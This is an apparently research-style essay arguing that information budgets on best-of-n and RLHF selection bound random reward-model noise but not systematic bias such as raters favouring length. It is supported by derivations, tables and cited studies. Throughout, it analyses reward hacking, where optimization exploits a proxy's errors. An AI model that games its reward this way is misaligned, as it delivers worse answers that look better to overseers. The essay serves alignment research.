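# Why information budgets on selection do not protect against systematic proxy bias

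## Choosing by a proxy and counting the bits of selection

Language models often do better when they write several answers to a question and a scoring program picks one. OpenAI's WebGPT, which used a web browser to help answer questions, worked this way. In its mid-sized version, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, a reward model scored them, and the system kept the one with the highest score (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021).

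A reward model is a language model that outputs a number instead of text. To train theirs, the WebGPT researchers showed people pairs of answers, asked which was better, and used about 16,000 of these comparisons to teach the reward model to predict people's choices. If one answer scores one point higher than another, the predicted chance that a person would prefer it is 73%. When the largest model generated 64 answers per question, people preferred the one with the highest reward-model score to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time.

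The reward model's score is a *proxy* for *true quality*, written q, which is what the chooser wants from an answer, whether or not anyone can measure it. For WebGPT, that meant something like relevance, coherence and support from trustworthy references. Developers use proxies because checking such things takes careful human work, as OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains, and doing that work for every candidate answer is impractical. The *reference policy* is the model before any selection or further training. "Policy" is a term from reinforcement learning, and here it means a probability for each possible answer to a given prompt. *Best-of-n* means drawing n answers from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

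Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score leaves the winner unchanged. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) builds on this point. It is therefore convenient to describe an answer by its percentile, the share of the reference policy's answers to that prompt that would score lower. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of 16 lands in the top 4.2% half the time, and the best of 64 lands in the top 1% nearly half the time.

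Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) selects in a similar way, but through training. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a language model writes summaries, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring text more likely. The training objective also subtracts a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point.

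Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, call best-of-n the simplest and most widely deployed way to align a model's outputs without retraining the model. The scorer doesn't have to be a reward model. Anthropic's researchers have experimented with choosing among parallel attempts by majority vote, by asking a second copy of the model to check the work, and by using a learned scoring function, as quoted in the Interconnects newsletter article *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling*.

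### Two ways of counting

Information theory measures a choice by how much it narrows the possibilities. An event with probability p carries log(1/p) units of information. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss carries one bit, and picking out one of 16 equally likely items takes four, since 2⁴ = 16. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The mathematics of selection mostly uses nats, so "log" below means the natural logarithm.

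*Mutual information* is the average amount by which learning one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For quantities X and Y it is

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\,\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

The fraction compares how often two values occur together with how often they would if X and Y were independent. When they are independent, the fraction is always 1, so the mutual information is zero.

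We can apply this to best-of-16 by numbering the candidates in the order the model wrote them. Before the scores are known, each number has the same 1-in-16 chance of winning, so the uncertainty about the winner is log 16, or four bits. Once the scores are known, no uncertainty remains unless there are ties. The mutual information between the scores and the choice is therefore four bits, and for n candidates it is log n. This is the maximum, because the uncertainty about a choice among n options is at most log n.

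A softer selection rule can use fewer bits. Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, show that ranking m candidates and picking at random among the top m₀ uses log₂(m/m₀) bits. Picking at random among the top 4 of 16 therefore uses two bits, the same as picking the best of 4.

The other count ignores the losing candidates and looks only at the answer that comes out. *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

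$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference policy produces answer y, and π(y) is the probability that selection returns y. If selection makes an answer eight times as likely, that answer contributes log 8. The formula averages these contributions, weighting each by π(y).

OpenAI gives a simple case. Keep drawing until an answer falls in some set, and the KL divergence is log(1/p), where p is the chance that a single draw falls in the set. So drawing until an answer lands in the top sixteenth by score costs log 16, or four bits. Best-of-16 is a looser filter than that. About 36% of the time none of the 16 draws lands in the top sixteenth, and the winner comes from further down. Its KL divergence is accordingly smaller:

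$$\mathrm{KL}\le\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The subtracted term comes from the distribution of the winner's percentile, written as a fraction u between 0 and 1. A single draw's percentile has a flat density of 1, and the percentile of the best of n draws has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The log of the ratio is log n + (n−1) log u. Since log u averages −1/n over the winners, the log ratio averages log n − (n−1)/n.

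| Candidates (n) | Mutual information, at most | KL divergence, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 nats (2 bits) | 0.64 nats (0.92 bits) |
| 16 | 2.77 nats (4 bits) | 1.84 nats (2.65 bits) |
| 64 | 4.16 nats (6 bits) | 3.17 nats (4.58 bits) |
| 60,000 | 11.0 nats (15.9 bits) | 10.0 nats (14.4 bits) |

The two ceilings always lie within one nat of each other, but they bound different quantities. Mutual information measures how strongly the scores determine which of the available candidates is chosen, while KL divergence measures how unusual the returned answer is compared with an ordinary draw from the reference policy.

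For several years papers treated the KL formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Best-of-16 returns the higher-scoring answer almost every time, but the KL divergence is at most one bit (0.69 nats), whereas the formula gives 1.84 nats. The formula is too high because samples repeat, and drawing the same answer again adds nothing to the search. When every individual answer is very unlikely, as with long text, and n is not too large, the formula is close to the true value. Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* that the formula is exact when each answer has its own score and the scores vary continuously.

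Neither count depends on how accurate the scores are. Ties aside, a scorer that measured true quality perfectly and one that ranked answers by length would both use four bits in best-of-16. This is easy to overlook because much of the theory of best-of-n assumed that the proxy and the true reward were the same, as Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) point out in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*.

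### Why a small budget looks safe

An *information budget* is a cap on either count. In best-of-n, the choice of n sets the cap. In RLHF, the cap is on KL divergence, and Mroueh writes the training problem as maximizing the reward while keeping KL divergence at or below a fixed amount. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes KL distance as "a resource to be spent". OpenAI reported in 2022 that on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL divergence of around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 candidates to reach the same divergence. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, so a budget for one method doesn't carry over to the other.

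Such a cap keeps the model close to the reference policy, so the model keeps most of that policy's abilities. It also keeps producing the kind of text that the reward model saw in training, which is one of the two purposes Stiennon and colleagues give for their KL penalty. For proxy error, though, the most important reason for a cap is statistical.

Any score contains some error, so the highest of many scores will tend to be too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In an example from Russo and Zou, an analyst measures how strongly each of 2,000 genes correlates with weight change and reports the strongest correlation. That gene's correlation will tend to be weaker in a replication study. This bias would not arise if the analyst had picked the gene before seeing the data. The more the choice depends on the noise, the larger the bias can be, and Russo and Zou prove an upper bound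 on the average error of the reported value in terms of mutual information. Smith (2017) puts the general lesson strongly in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*: "limiting the information revealed about the data strongly limits overfitting."

The argument needs some control over rare, enormous errors. Four bits are enough to single out a 1-in-16 event, and if the proxy is off by a million points in that event, then four bits buy a great deal of error. The usual condition is that the error be *sub-Gaussian with scale σ*, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Formally, an error X with mean zero qualifies if

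$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda X}\right]\le e^{\lambda^{2}\sigma^{2}/2}\quad\text{for every number }\lambda$$

where 𝔼 stands for the average. It follows that X exceeds 2σ at most 13.5% of the time, 3σ at most 1.1% of the time, and 4σ at most about 0.03% of the time. A normally distributed error meets the condition, and so does any error that stays within fixed limits, for a suitable σ.

Independent, normally distributed scoring errors inflate the winner's score only modestly, even when there are many candidates. Suppose all the candidates are equally good and their scores differ only through independent normal noise with a standard deviation of one point. The winner's *overstatement*, the amount by which its score exceeds its true quality, averages about 1.0 points for best-of-4, 1.8 for best-of-16 and 2.3 for best-of-64. Even with 60,000 candidates, it averages only a little over 4.

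It is therefore reasonable to hope that a choice that depends only weakly on the scores will pick up only a little of their error, so that a small budget makes an imperfect proxy safe to use. This is attractive because the developer needs to know only how large the reward model's errors tend to be and how many bits the selection uses, not where the model goes wrong. It also fits the common warning, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) repeats, that a larger n makes it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

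Jain and colleagues add random noise to each reward score before picking the winner. The noise makes the choice depend less on the scores, so it is harder for an outsider to work out whose ratings went into the reward model. It also limits how much selection exploits the proxy's errors. As the number of candidates grows, the average error in the selected answer levels off at a finite value, whereas under plain best-of-n it would keep rising. Their analysis assumes that the reward model's error is Gaussian with mean zero across the reference policy's answers.

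Gao and colleagues, who use these budgets, remark that a very small but well-aimed change could alter a model's behavior substantially within a small KL budget. Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that distance from the reference policy doesn't determine how exposed a system is, because a small move can concentrate probability on a nearby exploit. One of Wahi's examples is a scorer that rewards length without properly checking correctness.

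Length is a good test of the statistical argument. Russo and Zou treat noise as whatever changes from one replication to the next, but a preference for long answers persists, since new raters of the same kind will favor them too. OpenAI acknowledged that human preferences can miss what people care about, but set the problem aside to focus on the mathematics. When that problem is included, the claim to test is that the case for information budgets holds for random error, which is fresh at each rating, but fails for systematic error, which recurs and which a proxy can reward using very few bits of selection.

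## Constant offsets, systematic bias and independent noise

To separate systematic error from random error, write x for the prompt, y for a candidate answer and r for the proxy score that the answer receives:

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+c(x)+b(x,y)+\varepsilon$$

Here q is true quality, and the other three terms are errors. The errors differ in whether they can change which candidate wins and whether they recur when new raters of the same kind score the same answer.

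| Error | Can change the winner | Recurs with fresh raters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset, c(x) | No | Yes | Raters enjoy the topic and give every answer two extra points |
| Systematic bias, b(x,y) | Yes | Yes | Raters give longer answers more points |
| Independent noise, ε | Yes | No | One rater misreads a sentence |

An error can also be the same for every candidate but change from one occasion to the next. For example, a rater in a generous mood may add a point to every candidate's score one afternoon and not the next. Like a constant offset, this can't change which candidate wins, so the two can be treated alike when choosing.

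Raters who like length add something to the score of nearly every answer, and part of that addition is effectively constant, so separating the offset c from the bias b requires a convention. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) includes in the offset the average error over all the answers a model might give to a prompt, so the remaining bias averages zero across those answers.

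### An equal amount and an equal rule

An error shared by all the candidates does not change which one is chosen if it adds the same amount to every score. But an error can also be shared in the sense that raters apply the same rule to every candidate, such as "longer is better". That rule adds different amounts to different candidates' scores, so the wrong one can win.

Suppose answer A has 100 words and a true quality of 7, and answer B has 400 words and a true quality of 6. An offset of two points gives scores of 9 and 8, so A still wins. Suppose instead that raters add half a point for every 100 words. A then scores 7.5 and B scores 8, so B wins. Ten more raters with the same taste would give the same two scores, apart from noise. If the reference policy's answers average 250 words, then under the convention this error consists of an offset of 1.25 points for both answers and a bias of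 −0.75 for A and +0.75 for B. Only the 1.5-point gap between the two biases affects the choice.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) draws a related distinction between two kinds of failure under Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimize for it. "Regressional" failures are the winner's curse. In "extremal" failures, the proxy and the goal are related differently at extreme values. One of the paper's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. A second gauge of the same design would presumably read too low as well, so averaging the two would still rank a storm too low among windy days.

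Reward models are especially prone to arbitrary offsets because of how developers train them. In the standard Bradley-Terry model of pairwise comparisons, the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to a reward model's scores therefore leaves its fit to the comparisons unchanged. These offsets don't matter when a developer uses one reward model to choose among answers to one prompt, but they do when a developer takes the median or minimum of several reward models' scores, since each model may have a different offset. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

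*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone still don't determine the level or scale of the scores when a reward model also learns how uncertain each score is. Adding information about how likely individual answers are to clear two fixed quality thresholds determines both.

### Averaging over raters

Hiring more raters should help if they err separately, and how much it helps depends on how correlated their errors are. Let J raters score each answer, and omit the offset, so that rater j's error is b plus that rater's own noise. Across the reference policy's answers, let each rater's error have variance σ² and any two raters' errors have correlation ρ.

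The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are J variances of σ² each, and J(J−1) ordered pairs of different raters, each with covariance ρσ². Dividing by J², because the average is the sum divided by J, gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{J\sigma^2+J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2}=\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\rho\,\frac{J-1}{J}\right)$$

With uncorrelated errors, the variance is σ²/J and shrinks toward zero as J grows. With positive correlation, it never falls below ρσ². This floor is the variance of b, because the raters' noise terms are unrelated and only b makes their errors move together. Averaging therefore removes the noise but does not reduce the bias.

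It is often easier to think in terms of the number of fully independent raters who would give the same variance:

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

| Raters (J) | Effective number, ρ = 0 | Effective number, ρ = 0.2 | Effective number, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.98 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2 |

With ten raters and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is 0.55σ². Adding more raters cannot bring it below 0.5σ², so it can fall by at most another 0.05σ².

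Survey statisticians use the same correction for people interviewed in clusters, and call the denominator the Kish design effect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) derives the correction for judges who give right-or-wrong verdicts, with the same ceiling of 1/ρ effective judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) puts the effective number at about 2.2 for one panel of nine language-model judges.

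Afrin and Shihab carry the variance formula over to best-of-n. They assume that the averaged error is sub-Gaussian with some scale s across the candidates. The winner's overstatement then averages at most

$$c+s\sqrt{2\log n}$$

and its true quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most 2s√(2 log n) on average. The offset appears in the limit on overstatement but not in the limit on lost quality, because it can't change the choice. If the errors are normal with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the term s√(2 log n) for best-of-16 is 2.35 points with one rater, 1.75 with ten and 1.67 with an unlimited number. The scale s has to cover b as well as ε, so the result depends on how the bias is distributed over the candidates.

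### What disagreement can and cannot reveal

A developer who can't observe true quality might look at how much the judges disagree. If ten reward models give an answer nearly the same score, that seems like a reason to trust it. Afrin and Shihab work out what this check measures. They define disagreement as the average squared gap between each judge's score and the panel's mean score. The bias b is in every judge's score and therefore also in the mean, so it cancels in every gap. When all judges have the same offset, the expected values are

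$$\mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\mathrm{Var}(b)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}{J}$$

Suppose a panel of ten judges has a shared bias with variance 4 and independent noise with variance 0.1. Its expected disagreement is only 0.09, but the variance of its average error is 4.01. A second panel of ten has no bias and a noise variance of 4. Its expected disagreement is 3.6, forty times as high, but it is far more accurate, with an average error variance of 0.4.

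Disagreement can also mislead in the other direction. If one judge is more generous than the others on a particular prompt, disagreement goes up, but the winner can't change because the generosity raises every candidate's score equally.

Errors in simulated surveys divide into roughly the same three parts. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models imitate respondents from 12 countries on 60 opinion questions, and compared the simulated answers with real survey results. Error common to all six models made up 58% of the variance in their errors. Of that shared error, 65% was also the same in every country, so it cancels when a researcher subtracts one country's result from another's, just as c cancels between candidates. The shared error that varied between countries corresponds to b and made up 21% of the total variance.

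Zerhoudi also estimated the constant part from seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Disagreement among the models did not change, because the correction shifted all six models' estimates by the same amount.

Could a cleverer analysis of the scores find the bias? Afrin and Shihab prove that it can't without outside information, and the proof takes only a few lines. Take any function h(x,y) that averages zero over the candidates for a prompt. Add it to true quality and subtract it from the bias:

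$$q'=q+h,\qquad b'=b-h$$

Then q′ + c + b′ + ε equals q + c + b + ε, so every judge gives every answer the same score as before, even though the true quality is different. Anything computed from the scores alone, including averages, correlations and disagreement, is also the same.

Suppose, for example, that h rises with length. Long answers might be no better than short ones, with all the judges overrating them, or they might really be better, with the judges right. The scores are identical in both cases, and a larger panel of the same kind would only add more scores that fit both.

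In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer to 6 of 198 science questions. The paper sets two of these aside and traces the other four to a convention or rule of thumb the models shared. In a chemistry question about enthalpy of formation, for instance, one modeling assumption led them all to the same wrong number. No check based on agreement could have flagged these answers.

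The proof leaves two options. The first is to assume a structure for the judges' scores. Afrin and Shihab cite CARE, a 2026 method that models the scores as a mixture of hidden quality and hidden shared influences. If its assumptions about that mixture hold, CARE can separate the two without access to correct answers. The second option is to use evidence about quality from outside the panel, such as a program that checks whether a math answer is correct.

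Outside evidence has errors of its own, and these are easy to mistake for bias in the panel. Suppose a researcher uses a stronger judge's score in place of true quality. Whenever the stronger judge scores an answer too low, every judge on the panel appears to have scored it too high by the same amount. If the stronger judge's errors have variance τ² and are unrelated to the panel's, the variance of the panel's apparent shared error grows by τ², while the disagreement among its judges doesn't change. Afrin and Shihab show that a second outside measure removes the problem if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. The researcher computes the panel's errors against each measure and takes the covariance between the two sets. In their simulation, the true variance of the shared error was 0.625. One outside measure with τ² = 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, and two gave 0.623. Two closely related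 language models would not meet the condition of unrelated errors, since they may well make the same mistakes.

### Hard cases

Some errors are hard to classify as recurring or non-recurring. Training a reward model involves chance, for example in its starting weights and the order of its training data, so the model ends up scoring some answers too high and others too low by accident. Once the developer freezes the model, it makes the same error on the same answer every time, but a retrained model would make different errors.

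Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much reward models differ between training runs. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary test data for summaries and assistant dialogue, the standard deviation of the models' accuracy was less than one percentage point. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different best-of-16 answers more than half the time.

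Whether such an accident counts as b or ε depends on what the developer repeats. It is noise if the developer averages over many retrained reward models, but it acts as a bias if they train a language model against one frozen reward model, because every query returns the same error and training can exploit it. Anyone who calls an error "random" should therefore specify whether the fresh rater is a new model or another run of the old one.

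However, retraining with a new seed doesn't make all errors independent. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same base model with the same procedure but different seeds, and their errors still had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. Adding the second judge to a panel raised the effective number of judges by only 0.11. Eisenstein and colleagues also found errors that all their reward models made, such as giving high scores to a wordy reply that didn't answer the question. Errors of this kind persist after retraining and count as b on either reading.

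A bias that only some raters have still shifts the average preference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider the possibility that stressful working conditions shift some raters' preferences. If a fraction f of the labels has its preference probability shifted by δ, the overall probability shifts by fδ. For illustration, if the shift is 15 percentage points in 20% of labels, the overall probability rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits the 53% exactly learns a reward gap of 0.12 between two equally good answers. In the decomposition, the average shift is b, and each rater's departure from it is part of ε.

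The raters don't have to influence one another for this to happen. In the same illustration, 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200. The effective number of raters is 1,000 with no correlation inside the clusters and about 48 with a correlation of 0.1, but the shift is 3 points in both cases. Correlation affects how precisely a researcher can estimate the average label, but not how far that average is from the truth.

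A minority bias can make a panel look more independent than it is. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on up to 20% of 2,000 comparisons, choosing comparisons where judges who tend to favor a particular position on the page had already picked the answer that the reversal made wrong. At 20%, the average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number of judges implied by the formula rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but the accuracy of the panel's strongest majorities dropped to 79%. The affected judges erred together while others voted against them, so positive and negative correlations partly canceled, and for this reason a single average correlation can't show that a block of judges is outvoting the rest.

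Extra length is hardest to classify when it helps the reader, as a missing step, a warning or a second example may do. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis that split answers' win rates in comparisons into a part that doesn't depend on length and a part that comes from the amount of information. Longer answers won mainly because they had more information. If q includes being informative, much of the preference for longer answers belongs in q. If the chooser wants the shortest correct answer, the same preference is an error and belongs in b. This is the swap from Afrin and Shihab's proof, with h as the value of the extra information, so the chooser has to decide what counts as quality because the ratings can't determine it.

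A workable test for length bias is to hold fixed what the chooser cares about and see whether length still matters. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) do this in *One Bias After Another* with school math problems, where a correct solution can be short or long. Their stated target is the absence of a length effect once correctness is held fixed, "not global length neutrality". By that standard, penalizing length is as much a bias as rewarding it. Several newer reward models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for wordiness, penalized length and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

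Removing all length information from a score can therefore make the score worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports results from Bu and colleagues (2025), who tested two ways of weakening the link between length and reward. Both methods weakened it, but they also made the reward model worse at predicting people's preferences overall. On prompts where annotators favored the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. If the annotators were right about those prompts, the correction removed some of q along with b.

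## What the mutual-information bound covers and what it leaves out

The statistical case for information budgets rests on Russo and Zou's theorem about an analyst who picks one of many estimates to report. In best-of-n, the estimates are the candidates' proxy scores, and the one reported is the winner's. The theorem limits how far independent noise can inflate that score, but it places no limit on systematic bias, because of how it defines a "true" value.

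### The theorem

Write φᵢ for the score of candidate i, φ for the whole list of scores, and T for the number of the winning candidate. Let μᵢ = 𝔼[φᵢ] be the average score that candidate i would get if fresh raters of the same kind scored it over and over. Suppose each difference φᵢ − μᵢ is sub-Gaussian with scale σ. Then

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[\varphi_T-\mu_T]\right|\le\sigma\sqrt{2\,I(T;\varphi)}$$

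The left side is the average gap between the winner's winning score and the average score that fresh raters would give it. On the right, σ measures how noisy the ratings are, and the mutual information I(T;φ) measures how strongly the choice depends on them. Quadrupling the information doubles the upper limit on the gap. The bound holds for any selection rule, including a person's hunch after several rounds of looking at the scores, and it holds even if the candidates' errors are correlated.

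The proof starts from an inequality that goes back to Donsker and Varadhan. For any two distributions P and Q and any random quantity X,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\ge\mathbb{E}_P[X]-\log\mathbb{E}_Q\left[e^{X}\right]$$

Reweighting Q in proportion to e^X gives a new distribution. The left side of the inequality minus the right side equals the KL divergence of P from this new distribution, which is never negative, so the inequality holds. This means that if X is rarely large under Q, P has to be far from Q for X to be large on average under P.

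Now take one candidate i. Let Q be the distribution of its score over all occasions, and let P be the distribution of its score on the occasions when it wins. Winning scores tend to be lucky ones, so define the luck as Δᵢ = 𝔼[φᵢ | T = i] − μᵢ. Choose X = λ(φᵢ − μᵢ) for some number λ. Its average under P is λΔᵢ, and the sub-Gaussian condition keeps the logarithm at or below λ²σ²/2, so

$$\mathrm{KL}_i\ge\lambda\Delta_i-\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

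This holds for every λ. The right side is largest at λ = Δᵢ/σ², where it equals Δᵢ²/(2σ²). For example, winning scores inflated by two standard deviations require a divergence of at least 2 nats.

The last step averages over candidates, weighting each by its chance of winning. Mutual information is the average divergence between the distribution of the whole list of scores given the winner and its distribution in general. Looking only at the winner's own score can't increase that divergence. Therefore

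$$I(T;\varphi)\ge\sum_i P(T=i)\,\mathrm{KL}_i\ge\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_T^2]}{2\sigma^2}$$

The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so (𝔼[Δ_T])² ≤ 2σ²I(T;φ), and taking square roots gives the theorem.

### When the bound is nearly exact

If n candidates are equally good and their scores contain independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, best-of-n selection uses log n nats, and the ceiling on the winner's average inflation is σ√(2 log n). When σ is one point, the ceiling for 16 candidates is 2.35 points and the average inflation is 1.77. For 60,000 candidates, the ceiling is 4.69 and the average is about 4.27. Russo and Zou note that the ratio of average inflation to the ceiling approaches 1 as the number of candidates grows, so for this kind of noise the bound could be only slightly tighter.

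At the other extreme, a choice that ignores the scores uses no information, and the chosen score has no inflation. Only information about the noise in the reported number matters, so a choice can depend heavily on the data and still use none. In one of Russo and Zou's examples, a researcher measures many biological markers in the same samples, picks the marker whose measurements vary most, and reports its average. For normally distributed data, a sample's average is independent of its spread, so the choice contains no information about the errors in the averages, and the reported average is unbiased.

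### From the theorem to a safety guarantee

To use the theorem as a guarantee about proxies, one has to argue roughly as follows:

1. Each candidate's proxy score varies around μᵢ with sub-Gaussian noise of scale σ.
2. The selection rule uses at most B nats of information about the scores.
3. So the winner's score exceeds μ_T by at most σ√(2B) on average.
4. The winner's true quality is μ_T.
5. So the winner's overstatement is at most σ√(2B) on average.

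With half a point of noise and best-of-16 selection, this would guarantee an average overstatement below 1.2 points. A developer can estimate the noise from repeated ratings and enforce the budget, and step 3 follows from the theorem, but nothing supports step 4.

Russo and Zou never claim it for biased measurements. They define the true value of an estimate as the value one would expect over many replications of the study. That is a sensible target for someone who wants to know whether a gene's correlation with weight change will hold up in new patients. When people rate answers, though, a replication preserves more than quality. Fresh raters of the same kind bring the same constant offset and the same systematic bias, so

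$$\mu_i=q_i+c+b_i$$

Could one simply put q in place of μ and run the proof again? The proof needs errors that average zero before selection, and errors measured from q average c + bᵢ. If X = λ(φᵢ − qᵢ), the limit on the logarithm becomes λ(c + bᵢ) + λ²σ²/2. The extra term stays there through every later step, and the result is

$$\mathbb{E}[r_T-q_T]\le c+\mathbb{E}[b_T]+\sigma\sqrt{2\,I(T;\varphi)}$$

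A smaller budget shrinks the last term. It puts no limit on the average bias of the winner, 𝔼[b_T].

### A biased choice that uses no information

In the earlier example, answer A had 100 words and a true quality of 7, answer B had 400 words and a true quality of 6, and raters added half a point per 100 words. Now suppose the ratings contain no noise, so every group of such raters gives A exactly 7.5 and B exactly 8. B always wins, so the winner is known before anyone sees the scores, and the mutual information between the scores and the winner is zero.

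The theorem holds here. Its ceiling is zero, and the winner's score and its average score over fresh raters are both 8. But B's score is two points above its true quality, and the system has picked the worse answer. If the raters instead added five points per 100 words, B would score 26, which is 20 points above its true quality. B would win even if its quality were 10 points below A's, because its extra 300 words would add 15 points. The mutual information would still be zero, so even the strictest information budget would not limit how far a score can exceed true quality.

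It may seem odd that this choice uses no information when best-of-16 used four bits. The four bits came from a situation in which each of the 16 candidates had the same chance of winning before anyone scored them. Here the two answers are fixed and only the ratings could vary. One could let the candidates vary too, by drawing new ones on each occasion, but then μᵢ would be the average score of all the reference policy's answers. The theorem would limit how far the winner's score can rise above that average, and part of the rise may be real quality. (Bounds that use KL divergence take the proxy's error as a fixed function and the answer as the random draw, so in them the spread of b across answers does count toward σ.)

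The example still holds when the ratings are slightly noisy. If each rating has normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, A wins about once in 5,000 tries, the mutual information is about 0.002 nats, and the ceiling is 0.006 points. B's overstatement still averages two points, more than 300 times the ceiling.

A stronger bias lowers the ceiling further. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 estimates with unit noise, 999 with a mean of zero and one with a mean between 1 and 4. As the exceptional mean rose, that estimate was selected more reliably, so the information used, the ceiling and the actual inflation all fell. They correctly describe this as signal in the data reducing selection bias. But a preference for length shared by every rater also produces a reliable winner. If the raters add a full point per 100 words, B leads by 2 points rather than 0.5 and its overstatement doubles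 to 4 points, while the mutual information falls almost to zero.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar example with three possible outputs and no rating noise. The outputs' true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward gives 60% weight to acceptability and 40% to a spurious score. The worst output gets a higher reward than the best if its spurious score is more than 0.75 higher, and in the example it gets the highest reward of the three. The generator produces it only 2% of the time, so across ordinary outputs the reward still rises with acceptability, and the flaw would be hard to notice before optimization.

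### The same gap in learning bounds

A developer who trains a reward model on a sample of comparisons also needs to know whether it will perform as well on new answers. Bounds on the difference in performance, called the generalization error, use the same mathematics, and some papers present them as reassurance about reward models.

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended Russo and Zou's result from a finite list of estimates to learning algorithms with infinitely many possible outputs. Let S be a sample of N independent examples and W the model that the algorithm produces from them. Suppose each model's loss on a random example is sub-Gaussian with scale σ. Then the average loss on the sample and the average loss on the population differ in expectation by at most

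$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(W;S)}{N}}$$

The proof follows the same route as before. The only change is that a loss averaged over N independent examples has scale σ/√N.

Suppose a developer trains 1,000 versions of a reward model and keeps the one that best predicts the raters' choices in 16,000 fresh comparisons. The developer's choice can carry at most log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, of information about those comparisons. An error rate lies between 0 and 1, so σ is at most ½, and the bound is 1.5 percentage points. With 1.6 million comparisons the bound falls to 0.15 points, and it approaches zero as the number of comparisons grows.

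Xu and Raginsky define population loss under the same distribution that produced the sample. For a reward model, this means the loss on new comparisons labeled by the same kind of raters. Suppose these raters choose the worse answer in 20% of comparisons because it is longer, and the reward model learns to predict them perfectly. Its loss is zero on both the sample and the population, but it still prefers the worse answer in 20% of comparisons. Increasing the sample from 16,000 comparisons to 1.6 million would not change this.

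PAC-Bayes bounds, an older family, have the same limitation. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) One fixes a distribution P over possible rules before seeing the data and lets the data determine a new distribution Q. In the version that McAllester (2013) gives in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, if losses lie between 0 and 1 and one sets the bound's adjustable constant to 10 in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ

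$$L(Q)\le\frac{20}{19}\,\hat L(Q)+\frac{200}{19N}\left(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here L̂(Q) is the average loss on the sample and L(Q) is the average loss on the population, both computed with the same labels. The KL divergence compares distributions over rules, not distributions over answers as in the RLHF penalty. If the divergence is fixed, the second term vanishes as N grows, and the bound approaches 20/19 of the loss on the sample.

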